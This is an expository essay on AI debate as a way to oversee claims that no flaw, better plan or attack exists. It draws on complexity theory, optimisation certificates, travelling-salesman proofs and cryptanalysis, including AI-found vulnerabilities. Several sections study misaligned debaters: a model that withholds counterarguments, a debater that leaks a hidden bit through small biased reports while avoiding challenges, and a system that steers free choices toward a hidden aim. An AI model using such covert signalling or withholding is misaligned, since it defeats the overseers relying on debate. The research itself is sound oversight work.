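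This procedure exposes a false "yes", but the program might also output "no" for a formula that has a solution. To catch this, the debater writes a new formula, φ, expressing the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which this procedure finds no solution". This is possible because the program is fast enough for a formula of manageable size to describe everything it does. Suppose the statement is true for the chosen n. Running the procedure on φ then has three possible outcomes.

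- The program contradicts itself, and the debater has its three formulas.
- The program says that φ has no solution. Since φ does have one, this answer is wrong.
- The procedure finds a solution to φ. The solution spells out a satisfiable formula on which the procedure fails. Running the procedure on that formula produces either a wrong "no" or a contradiction.

In a debate, the judge can easily check a contradiction, or a solution to a formula that the program labeled unsatisfiable. But if the program wrongly outputs "no" for φ itself, the honest debater may find the mistake but have no solution to φ that would prove it to the judge.

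The method also works only if the debater has the program's code, the program is fast, and it fails at the length the debater chooses. P ≠ NP guarantees that it fails at infinitely many lengths, but not at every length. For fast programs that make random choices, Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* shows how to generate formulas on which the program errs almost a third of the time, assuming that no such program solves the problem reliably.

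Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences*, call an efficient procedure for finding such counterexamples a refuter. They show that many other problems, including some in PSPACE whose answers probably have no short certificates, have refuters if these problems are as hard as theorists believe. A refuter for one of those PSPACE problems can find an input that the program gets wrong, but there is no apparent way to check that the program's answer is wrong.

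Chen and colleagues also show that proving a flaw exists can be easy even when producing an example is very hard. Suppose a program has to tell strings with slightly fewer than half ones from strings with slightly more, but reads too few digits to do so reliably. A standard statistical argument proves that it must fail on some string. Yet a sufficiently simple refuter, meaning a procedure that produces failing strings, would prove P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An honest debater should therefore offer the judge the statistical proof instead of looking for the string. For some other problems, no refuter exists at all.

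A typical "no bug" claim doesn't meet the conditions for a refuter. A payroll program, for example, solves a computationally easy problem, so complexity theory gives no reason to think it must fail. Searching for contradictions is still useful, because two answers that can't both be right refute a claim of correctness even if nobody knows which is wrong.

### How well AI systems find flaws

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found signs that language models asked to criticise an answer could recognise flaws they did not state. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the same work as finding that larger models write better criticism but produce answers that are harder to criticise. So making both debaters stronger doesn't automatically favour the one looking for the flaw.

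Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. The weaker model, the judge, then labelled the solution right or wrong. For comparison, they also ran the process without a critic, a format known as consultancy.

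They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see how often it had worked through the solution itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the solution itself, without and with a critic |
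|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small changes are not. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic helped by giving the judge something to check, such as an input on which the code failed.

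Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was both better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone and paired with a judge that checked its criticism instead of summarising it. Both conditions failed in the two critic-judge pairs that didn't improve, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With only five pairs, the researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis. Where the critic helped, its opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

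"This solution is correct" is a claim that no flaw exists, and the critics more often failed to object to a wrong solution than invented objections to a correct one. The experiment was still easier for the critics than a debate with a liar would be, because the proposers were trying to solve the problems and had no reason to hide a flaw.

Security bugs show that a short refutation can go unfound for decades. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human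 steering. This is the company's account of its own product, though the OpenBSD bug now has a patch.

VentureBeat reports that two packets of network data can crash any server with a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. The claim "nobody can crash this system remotely" was therefore false for all that time, and a judge could have checked the refutation in moments. The search that found the bug cost about $20,000, although the run that succeeded cost under $50. An honest debater has to budget for the whole search because it can't know in advance which run will succeed.

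### Demanding a proof that no flaw exists

A judge could refuse to accept "there is no bug" without positive evidence. The strongest kind is formal verification, in which a computer checks each line of a proof that the program meets a written specification. If the proof is sound and the specification rules out crashes, no input can crash the program, so the honest debater doesn't need to search for one.

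This standard is strict, and some honest debaters will fail it. Proving that no input crashes a program means refuting the claim that some input does, so the limits on refuting false existence claims also apply. Even a simple true statement may have no known proof much shorter than the Pythagorean triples proof. A debater that writes both the program and the proof is better placed, because it can choose a design that is easy to verify.

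Requiring a complete argument takes a lot of work, even when people do the checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in doubly-efficient debate, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could demand computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that depend on human judgement.

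A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that throws away its input and prints nothing meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The claim that a specification leaves nothing out is another claim that no flaw exists, and no computer can check it against what people had in mind.

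There is a small gap of this kind between the formal proof of one of the main theorems on doubly-efficient debate and the protocol in the published paper. The researchers wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The protocol in the proof gets its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters, and it uses different constants. The researchers tell readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the formal version. Anyone who relies on the theorem for the published protocol has to check that these differences don't matter.

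Tests can have the same problem as specifications. While running debates on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found tests that didn't match the task descriptions, and they built a corrected version. Software can also fail when its environment doesn't match the proof's assumptions. In an example from the paper on prover-estimator debate, a programmer relies on a software library's documentation, but the version in use behaves differently. A proof based on the documentation would be valid, and the program could still fail.

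Formal verification is still valuable because the specification is often much shorter than the program. The specification "the program never crashes" takes one line, and a judge can check it for omissions far more easily than they can search a million lines of code for a bug. Formal verification is least useful for claims such as "this contract has no harmful loophole", where nobody can write down exactly what counts as harmful.

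### Whether someone would have found the flaw by now

A debater who can't prove that a program has no bugs may argue that experts have searched it for years and found nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on d, the probability that the search would find a bug if there were one. If p is the probability of a bug before the search, then the probability after a search that finds nothing is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

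Suppose p is 50%. If the search had a 90% chance of success, its failure lowers the probability of a bug to 9%. If the billion random tests from earlier, which had a 0.09% chance of success, find no bug, the probability stays at almost exactly 50%. If p is 99%, as it might be for a large program, even the failure of a search with a 90% chance of success leaves the probability of a bug at 91%.

The number of years code has gone without anyone finding a bug is a poor guide to whether it has one. According to VentureBeat, people had reviewed the OpenBSD code and tested it with fuzzers, which are programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs, without finding the 27-year-old bug. What one AI model finds may also be a poor guide to what the next will find. VentureBeat reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, while the earlier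 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice.

Mathematics has similar cases. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. The 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the 2026 version.

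We can estimate d by planting known bugs in similar programs and counting how many the searchers find. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the work on doubly-efficient debate, proposes a related test for debaters. Suppose Alice says she can tell which ranges contain a factor of a large number. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she bluffs.

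In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the planted problem were as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption in a useful way. Some problems don't allow planting at all, such as the post's example of a puzzle that asks for an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a prescribed output. Bob would have to solve the puzzle himself to plant a solution, unless he were allowed to choose the output, in which case he could pick an input first and use whatever output it produced.

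The bugs that are easiest to plant may also be the easiest to find, so a searcher who catches every planted bug could still miss one like OpenBSD's.

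## Claims that a plan is the best available

One better plan refutes the claim "this is the best plan", just as one crashing input refutes "there is no bug". But a judge can confirm the crash by running the program, while confirming that a plan is better requires the judge to compare it with the original and decide between them.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. Nobody can tell from this answer alone whether somewhere else would be better. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it.

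If the judge can rank any two destinations, one statement from each debater is enough. Whenever Alice names a place that isn't the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. She claims that her destination x ranks at least as high as every destination y, and the judge tests this by comparing x with the one y that Bob picks.

Debate saves the judge a lot of work. A judge who used a knockout tournament to find the best of 1,024 destinations would make 1,023 comparisons over ten rounds. In a debate, the judge makes only one, because Bob has already searched the other destinations.

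In the example, Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing Alice's objection, and sure of Alaska before hearing Bob's reply. So the debaters continue until one resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

Alice can't avoid losing by switching to Hawaii. Even if Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali, Bob wins because Bali was enough to show that Alaska isn't the best. His win gives Alice a reason to open with a better destination next time, though it doesn't show that Bali is the best.

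### What Bob and the judge must be able to do

The two-statement argument assumes that Bob can find a better plan if there is one, that the judge can compare it with Alice's, and that everyone agrees which plans are available.

Bob only needs to find a plan that beats Alice's, not the best one. Almost any sensible alternative will do if her plan is poor, but if it is nearly the best, very few plans beat it, and looking for one can take as much work as looking for a rare bug.

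Bob may also know of a better plan and keep quiet about it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the possibility that a model might avoid certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. One check it proposes is to take many samples from a trusted model, keep the best, and use the result to estimate how much a debater should be able to find. If the trusted model suggests a better vacation than either debater mentions, the debaters are either missing good plans or withholding them.

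Comparing two plans can be as hard as finding them. Few people could tell which of two opening moves in Go is better. Irving and colleagues point out that two copies of a strong program can debate a move by playing the game out, after which even a novice can count the score. One game is only evidence about the move, since the players may make mistakes later. Plans such as vacations can't be compared this way, because nobody can play them out and score the results.

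The judge's preferences also have to be consistent. A judge might prefer Bali to Alaska for the warmth, Hawaii to Bali because it needs no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii for the price. Bob can then beat any opening answer, and training will reward speaking second instead of finding a good destination.

We have so far learned little from experiments about how well judges compare open-ended plans. The results on code and logic puzzles described earlier come from tasks with right and wrong answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic way to score an answer, to future work, and notes that scalable oversight would be most valuable for them.

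The dispute over the passport was really about whether Bali was available. If Bob can name any plan he likes, he can dishonestly beat a good plan by proposing a villa that someone else has already booked. The judge could instead fix the list of plans in advance, but then an honest Bob couldn't suggest going a month later, when everything is cheaper.

### A best plan with a two-line proof

For some problems, a debater can prove that no plan is better, so the judge doesn't have to rely on Bob's search. For example, suppose a workshop makes x batches of paint and y batches of varnish. Paint earns 3 per batch and varnish earns 2, so the workshop wants to maximise 3x + 2y. It can make at most 4 batches in total (x + y ≤ 4) and has enough pigment for at most 2 batches of paint (x ≤ 2). Neither amount can be negative, but fractions of a batch are allowed.

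The lying debater says the best plan is one batch of paint and three of varnish, which earns 9. The honest debater refutes this with two batches of each, which earn 10.

The honest debater can also prove that no plan within the limits earns more than 10. Doubling the limit on total batches gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the pigment limit, x ≤ 2, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, and 3x + 2y is the amount the plan earns.

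The proof consists of two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. In general, the multipliers can be any numbers u and v that are not negative. If u + v is at least 3 and u is at least 2, the combined limits cover the earnings from both products, so no plan can earn more than 4u + 2v. Finding the u and v that make this ceiling as low as possible is called the dual problem, and its solution is u = 2, v = 1.

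The workshop's problem is a linear program, meaning that the goal and the limits are all sums of fixed multiples of the quantities. By the duality theorem, if such a problem has a best plan, the lowest ceiling equals that plan's score. So every true claim that a plan is best has a proof with one multiplier per limit, and fast algorithms can find it. The judge can safely demand this proof from anyone who claims a plan is best, because an honest debater can always supply it.

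But the proof covers only plans within the limits it assumes. If the workshop can buy more pigment from another supplier, it can make four batches of paint and earn 12. The judge's proof would still be valid, but it would not cover this plan.

### Shortest tours

Proofs of this kind get harder when the choices come in whole units. Suppose a contractor is offered three jobs, any two of which clash. Let x, y and z each be 1 if the contractor takes that job and 0 otherwise, so that x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding the three limits and halving the result gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5. Because the total must be a whole number, the judge can round 1.5 down to 1, which proves that the contractor can take at most one job. Larger problems can need thousands of extra limits like this one, and even those may not be enough to prove that a plan is the best available.

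The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. To prove that a tour is the shortest, researchers first allow a tour to use fractions of a link between two stops. This turns the problem into a linear program, whose dual gives a length that no real tour can beat. They then raise this lower bound by adding rules that every real tour obeys. If the bound is still too low, they can use branch and bound, which means picking a link and dealing separately with the tours that use it and the tours that don't, splitting again as needed.

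In 1954, Dantzig and colleagues gave a proof, short enough to check by hand, that a tour of 49 US cities was the shortest possible. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a much larger case, which took more than 136 years of processor time to solve. The certificate is only 32.2 megabytes, but checking it took about 569 hours of computing.

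Proving that a tour is the best can be much harder than finding it, as in a more recent case described in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* and *korea81998 Computation*. In December 2024, Keld Helsgaun, an expert on finding good tours, received the table of walking times. Within about an hour, he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, which turned out to be the shortest possible. The whole project, including the proof, took about three months and 44 years of processor time.

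A liar who said Helsgaun's first tour was the shortest would have been safe from refutation for a day. After that, an honest debater could have refuted the claim by showing the judge the second, shorter tour, whose length a computer can check by adding up 81,998 walking times. But an honest debater who said the second tour was the shortest would have needed months to prove it.

Theoretical results suggest that such proofs become impractical as problems grow. For n stops placed at random, *Separating subadditive Euclidean functionals* (2015) shows that branch and bound with certain standard lower bounds almost surely needs at least e^(cn/(log n)^6) cases, for some positive constant c. *Comb inequalities for typical Euclidean TSP instances* (2020) extends this result to a stronger family of bounds. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) proves that some travelling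 salesman problems need exponentially many cases even with a much more general way of splitting each problem into cases.

These theorems imply little about problems of the sizes people have solved. With 81,998 stops, n/(log n)^6 is only about 0.04, so unless c is large, the formula in the 2015 paper gives a lower bound of barely more than one case, while the search for the Korean tour examined 2,121. The theorems also don't rule out shorter proofs by other methods, though if NP and coNP differ, no method gives short proofs for every travelling salesman problem.

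### Claims weaker than "best"

A judge who doesn't need the best plan can ask the debaters to argue about a weaker claim. Helsgaun's first tour shows how the alternatives compare.

| Claim about the tour of 15,399,990 seconds | Status | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is the shortest | False | Any tour that is even a second shorter |
| It is the shortest known | True until the next day | A record of a shorter tour |
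| It is at most 5% longer than the shortest | True | A tour shorter than 14,666,658 seconds |
| It is good enough, because it takes under 180 days | True | Walking times that add up to 180 days or more |

The claim that a plan is "good enough" is the easiest of these to refute when it is false, because the opponent only has to show that the plan misses a stated target, without finding another plan. However, the judge has to set the target and may set it too low. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a way to get good-enough outputs from a powerful, untrusted optimiser, and warns that an output with an excellent score may also have been chosen for another purpose.

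To refute the claim that a plan is the "best known", an opponent has to search the records instead of every possible plan. This usually takes little work if the records are public. But the judge learns little from the claim if few people have worked on the problem, or if somebody has a better plan and hasn't published it.

For any given plan, "within 5% of best" is harder to refute than "best", because an alternative has to be better by more than 5%. But the weaker claim is true of plans that fall just short of the best, so a liar must defend a plan that is more than 5% worse than the best. Helsgaun's first tour was only 0.09% longer than the shortest. After an hour's work, an honest debater could have used that tour to refute a false "within 5%" claim about any tour more than about 5.1% longer than the shortest.

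This doesn't work for every problem. If the distances between stops can be arbitrary numbers and P and NP differ, no fast method always finds a tour within 5% of the shortest.

A true "within 5%" claim is also easier to prove, because the lower bound doesn't have to be exact. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour of 71,009 places in China with length 4,566,506 and a proven lower bound of 4,565,452. The tour is therefore at most about 0.023% longer than the shortest one, though a shorter tour may exist. A judge could ask for a bound like this before accepting a plan, and ask for proof that the plan is the best only if the remaining difference matters.

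### Plans that nobody can rank

So far every plan has had a single score, but most designs have to be good in several ways. Suppose one water pump costs $1,000 and lasts five years, while another costs $1,500 and lasts nine. If Alice says the first is the better buy, Bob can refute her with the second only if the judge decides that four more years are worth the extra $500. He wouldn't need that decision if he could point to a pump that costs $900 and lasts six years, because it is both cheaper and longer-lasting than Alice's.

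Such clear refutations become rare as the number of criteria grows. If each of ten independent criteria is equally likely to favour either of two plans, the chance that Bob's plan wins on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters argue that nobody can tell which plan is best. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To refute this, Bob has to show an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't think is offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. For the pumps, he could ask whether the judge would pay $500 for four more years. If the answer is a clear yes, the judge could compare the pumps after all.

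The judge should reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater successfully defends it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game that may be too long for the debate. If the debate allows 100 moves, Alice can say that this isn't enough to decide who wins. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her.

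Alice has to keep the game going against an opponent who is trying to end it, so it isn't enough to point out that a long game is possible. Researchers have constructed games of Go lasting more than 10^47 moves, although professional games rarely last more than 400.

The claim "Nobody can settle this in a short debate" is itself universal, and Bob may fail to find the short argument that would refute it. Debaters will plead ignorance whenever a question is hard if the judge accepts that plea too easily, and they will have to sound more certain than they are if the judge almost never accepts it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people can measure only part of this problem. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice when a debater answered confidently instead of admitting ignorance and its opponent couldn't show that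 the debater didn't know.

### Choosing among equally good plans

Now suppose that paint and varnish both earn 2 per batch. The workshop earns 8 from any plan with four batches in total and no more than two of paint, and doubling the four-batch limit proves that it can't earn more. A debater might recommend two batches of paint and two of varnish because it wants to help the company that sells pigment. It can truthfully say that no plan earns more, so the honest debater has nothing to refute.

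If the judge had said to buy as little pigment as possible, the opponent could have refuted the recommendation by proposing four batches of varnish. But people rarely think of everything they care about when they state a goal.

This debater is in the same position as the one Holland and colleagues model, which pursues a hidden objective while it keeps winning. In one of their examples, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody had asked about the cause.

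Their mathematical results concern a debater that leaks one hidden yes-or-no fact. In each of T rounds, Alice reports a probability, and Bob can challenge reports that look wrong. Alice raises every report by a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times the K from doubly-efficient debate, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the computation under debate gives the answer she is defending. The information she leaks is at least proportional to Δ²T until she has fully revealed the fact. Larger shifts leak the fact faster, but Bob is more likely to catch them.

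The leak in this model can be very slow. With K = 1, the largest of these safe shifts is about 1/2,400, and Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million rounds. A free choice among plans can reveal far more at once, since a debater that picks one of 1,024 equally good plans can send ten bits to anyone who knows the code.

Holland and colleagues also propose a defence that lets Bob challenge the average error over the last W reports as well as any single report. This catches steady shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, and a debater that makes them wins at most 1 time in 150. With W = 10,000, it catches shifts as small as 1/(100d), but the judge has to check 10,000 reports. The guarantee covers only steady shifts in one direction. A debater could still encode the secret in a pattern of alternating upward and downward shifts, which would cancel out in the average.

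The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how to stop an AI system from using its free choices for harm. Its post *Unexploitable search* gives the example of a system that offers sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. One reader objected that this isn't a free choice between equally good answers, because advice that mentions what the researchers missed is better. A judge comparing the two would prefer that advice if they could recognise the problem once someone pointed it out. The reply was that the danger remains if nobody can find a convincing explanation of the problem, or if the harm comes from many separate choices that no overseer sees together.

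The post proposes a game that makes the choice unpredictable. Bob flags some possible answers as bad, and Alice then gives an answer without knowing which ones he flagged. Alice wins if her answer isn't flagged. If it is, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged answer that scores about as well.

With four equally good plans, Bob's best strategy is to flag all but one. If Alice always gives the same plan, Bob can flag it every time and win. If she chooses at random, she wins a quarter of the time, whichever plan Bob leaves unflagged. So Alice's best strategy is to choose at random, which means she can't favour the pigment seller.

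Random choice offers limited protection against harm. The post assumes that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, and concludes that at least half of Alice's answers will be good. A hidden aim that needs the harmful option in 20 separate choices, each with a probability of one half, succeeds about once in a million attempts, but one that needs only a single harmful choice succeeds half the time. The same reader objected that the game could even make a well-behaved Alice choose harmful answers half the time. The reply was that harmful answers should be a small minority of the high-scoring ones, and that the main purpose is to stop Alice from coordinating many choices towards one hidden end.

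The argument for random choice also assumes unlimited computing power. A simpler idea is to require the answer to satisfy a randomly chosen rule, but finding such an answer takes about 2^k attempts if only one in 2^k satisfies the rule. The post notes that k could be in the thousands for code, where a model can vary comments, spacing and variable names. It suggests that Bob flag answers using short written descriptions, which would ignore most of these trivial differences.

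The reader preferred to penalise answers that differ greatly from how a person would have continued the same work. AISI replied that this requires sufficiently capable people, who may not exist for the most advanced research. In the same discussion, AISI proposed testing its game on a model deliberately trained to write code with security holes, to see whether playing the game brings the number of holes back to normal.

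## Cryptographic hardness and secrets held by the lying debater

A debater who calls an encryption scheme secure makes a claim about every method of attack, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. If the claim is false, the honest debater has to find an attack that works. A liar has a further advantage if it built the hard problem itself and kept the solution, because then only the honest debater doesn't know the answer. This case needs a different remedy from one in which neither debater knows of an attack.

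### Why nobody can prove that a scheme is secure

Most encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. More exactly, a function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) quickly, but every fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Multiplying two large random primes appears to be an example, since factoring the product is hard.

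Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Suppose P = NP, and an attacker has the output y of some fast function. The question "Is there an input that begins with 1 and produces y?" is in NP, because such an input is a certificate for "yes", so the attacker could answer it quickly. The attacker could then fix the first digit, ask about the second, and recover an input of 600 binary digits after 600 questions, so the function would not be one-way. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough to make encryption secure, because it would show only that some instances are hard, and encryption needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

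A judge therefore can't demand a proof from a debater who says "no efficient attack on this scheme exists", since an honest debater couldn't supply one either. Cryptographers rely instead on reductions, which are proofs that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some well-known mathematical problem, and on the record of people trying and failing to solve that problem.

A reduction helps only if the scheme uses the problem in the way the proof assumes. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to attack published schemes and reports that eight of the schemes fail to deliver what their designers claimed. In each case the fault lay in how the scheme used its hard problem, not in the problem itself. Each failure came with evidence that anyone can check. For one signature scheme, the evidence included two different messages for which its hash function gives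 the same digest, the short output that the scheme signs. A liar who said that nobody could find two such messages would lose as soon as the honest debater showed them, because the judge could check them by running the function twice.

### Eleven years without an attack

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It is built on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. On 5 July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its programme for choosing such schemes. On 30 July Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, showed how to recover SIKE's secret keys on an ordinary computer.

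*Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) lists the running times of Castryck and Decru's first program on a single processor core. In under five minutes, it solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. It broke the weakest version of SIKE proposed to NIST in less than an hour, and the other three in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for the weakest version to about ten minutes. In a talk under the same title, Castryck and Decru (2023) said the best earlier general attack took about the fourth root of p steps, where p is the prime the scheme uses. For the weakest version, p has 434 binary digits, so that attack would have taken about 2^108 steps.

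A judge could check this refutation without understanding any of the mathematics by generating a SIKE key pair, giving the public key to the honest debater, and waiting an hour for the debater to recover the private key.

A month before SIKE was broken, the honest debater would have had no attack to show. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Chris Peikert as saying that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme appears, arrive in a series of improvements, or weaken the scheme without destroying it. SIKE instead went from "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" to a total break. Experts had searched for a long time, but their searches evidently had little chance of finding this attack, so their failure was weak evidence that SIKE was secure.

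The attack uses extra points that the two parties exchange, and Sutherland notes that these had always been a concern. It also uses a theorem that Kani published in 1997, well before SIDH existed. In 2021, an honest debater could have cited the extra points to argue for a lower probability that SIKE was secure, but this would not have refuted the claim.

### What AI systems have found

AI systems now do some of the searching for cryptographic attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was then a candidate to become a NIST standard. The model had also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affects systems in use.

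According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model found a vulnerability in HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000, after experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years. One agent working on HAWK tried to dismiss the successful idea as infeasible before another made it work. On AES, the model at first refused to continue because the problem was "just genuinely hard", but after a researcher pressed it for new ideas, it found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks on the form of the cipher it was studying. A debater can therefore sincerely report that no better attack exists and then find one, so a judge should treat the report as evidence about the search so far.

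The attack on HAWK was much harder to check than the attack on SIKE. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), reports that the published program recovers keys only for a deliberately weakened test version, taking an average of 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Attacks on the full versions remain impractical. Anthropic's staff needed almost a month to convince themselves that the method was correct.

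HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* explains that the attack cut HAWK's security strength by about half, and that doubling the key size to compensate would have made the scheme less efficient than its competitors. So the attack refuted the claim that HAWK is as strong as its designers said, but not the claim that nobody can forge a HAWK signature in practice.

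The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, announced by Anthropic on 30 November 2026, for some of the mathematical problems behind these two NIST standards. Nobody can run it yet, and it beats earlier methods only at problem sizes far beyond those in use. An independent group of 21 cryptographers found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

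The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites the engineer Keegan Ryan, who said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. A debate judge would therefore have to rely on a proof instead of a demonstration. Anthropic published 132 main statements with computer-checked proofs and left readers to check whether those statements match its papers.

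The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as writing that it had tested whether the result could threaten widely used systems, and that "it could not". The tests can show only that Anthropic found no way to do it. The review group expects others to improve the attack, and says a key question is whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

People who have to choose a scheme can act without settling that question. The review group recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also want organisations to build systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly. Likewise, a judge who can't tell whether a scheme is secure could ask the debaters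 which course of action would do the least harm if it isn't.

### A number that the liar built

Suppose Alice picks two secret primes of about 309 digits each and multiplies them to get N. She puts N in a program that unlocks a door when someone enters a number that divides N and ends in 7. She then tells the judge that no input unlocks the door.

If N were 8,051, Bob could quickly find the factors 83 and 97 and open the door with 97. With a 617-digit N, he can't find them. The remainder calculation based on Fermat's theorem shows that N has factors, but not what their last digits are. If N ends in 1, its two prime factors must both end in 1, both end in 9, or end in 3 and 7. For randomly chosen primes, the chance of 3 and 7 is about one half, and nobody knows a fast way to do better than guessing with those odds.

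If neither debater knows a number's factors, as with RSA-2048, a debater who makes a claim about the factors' last digits is guessing, and the other debater can't do any better. The judge learns nothing, but neither side gains by lying. When Alice builds N herself, however, she can choose the primes so that her claim is false every time, and she can produce the factors whenever she likes.

But because Alice built N, the judge can fairly ask her to prove her claim. If she is telling the truth, she can show the two factors. She can also prove that neither factor ends in 7 without revealing them. For a prime above 5, some square leaves remainder 5 when divided by the prime if and only if the prime ends in 1 or 9. So if Alice produces a number r whose square leaves remainder 5 when divided by N, both factors must end in 1 or 9.

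For example, if N is 341, which is 11 × 31, then r can be 37, because 37² is 1,369, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 341. Someone who knows the factors of N can calculate r quickly, but if one of the factors ends in 7, no such r exists. Putting the burden of proof on Alice therefore exposes her if she is lying and doesn't hurt her if she is honest, as long as the judge knows that she built N. It would be unfair to a debater who found N in an old textbook and might not know its factors.

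### Hidden trapdoors in published primes

In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) planted a secret in a prime number of the kind used to protect internet traffic. Many systems publish a large prime p and a number g. Each user picks a private number x and reveals the remainder when g^x is divided by p. Security depends on how hard it is to recover x from this remainder, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Large numbers of users often share the same p.

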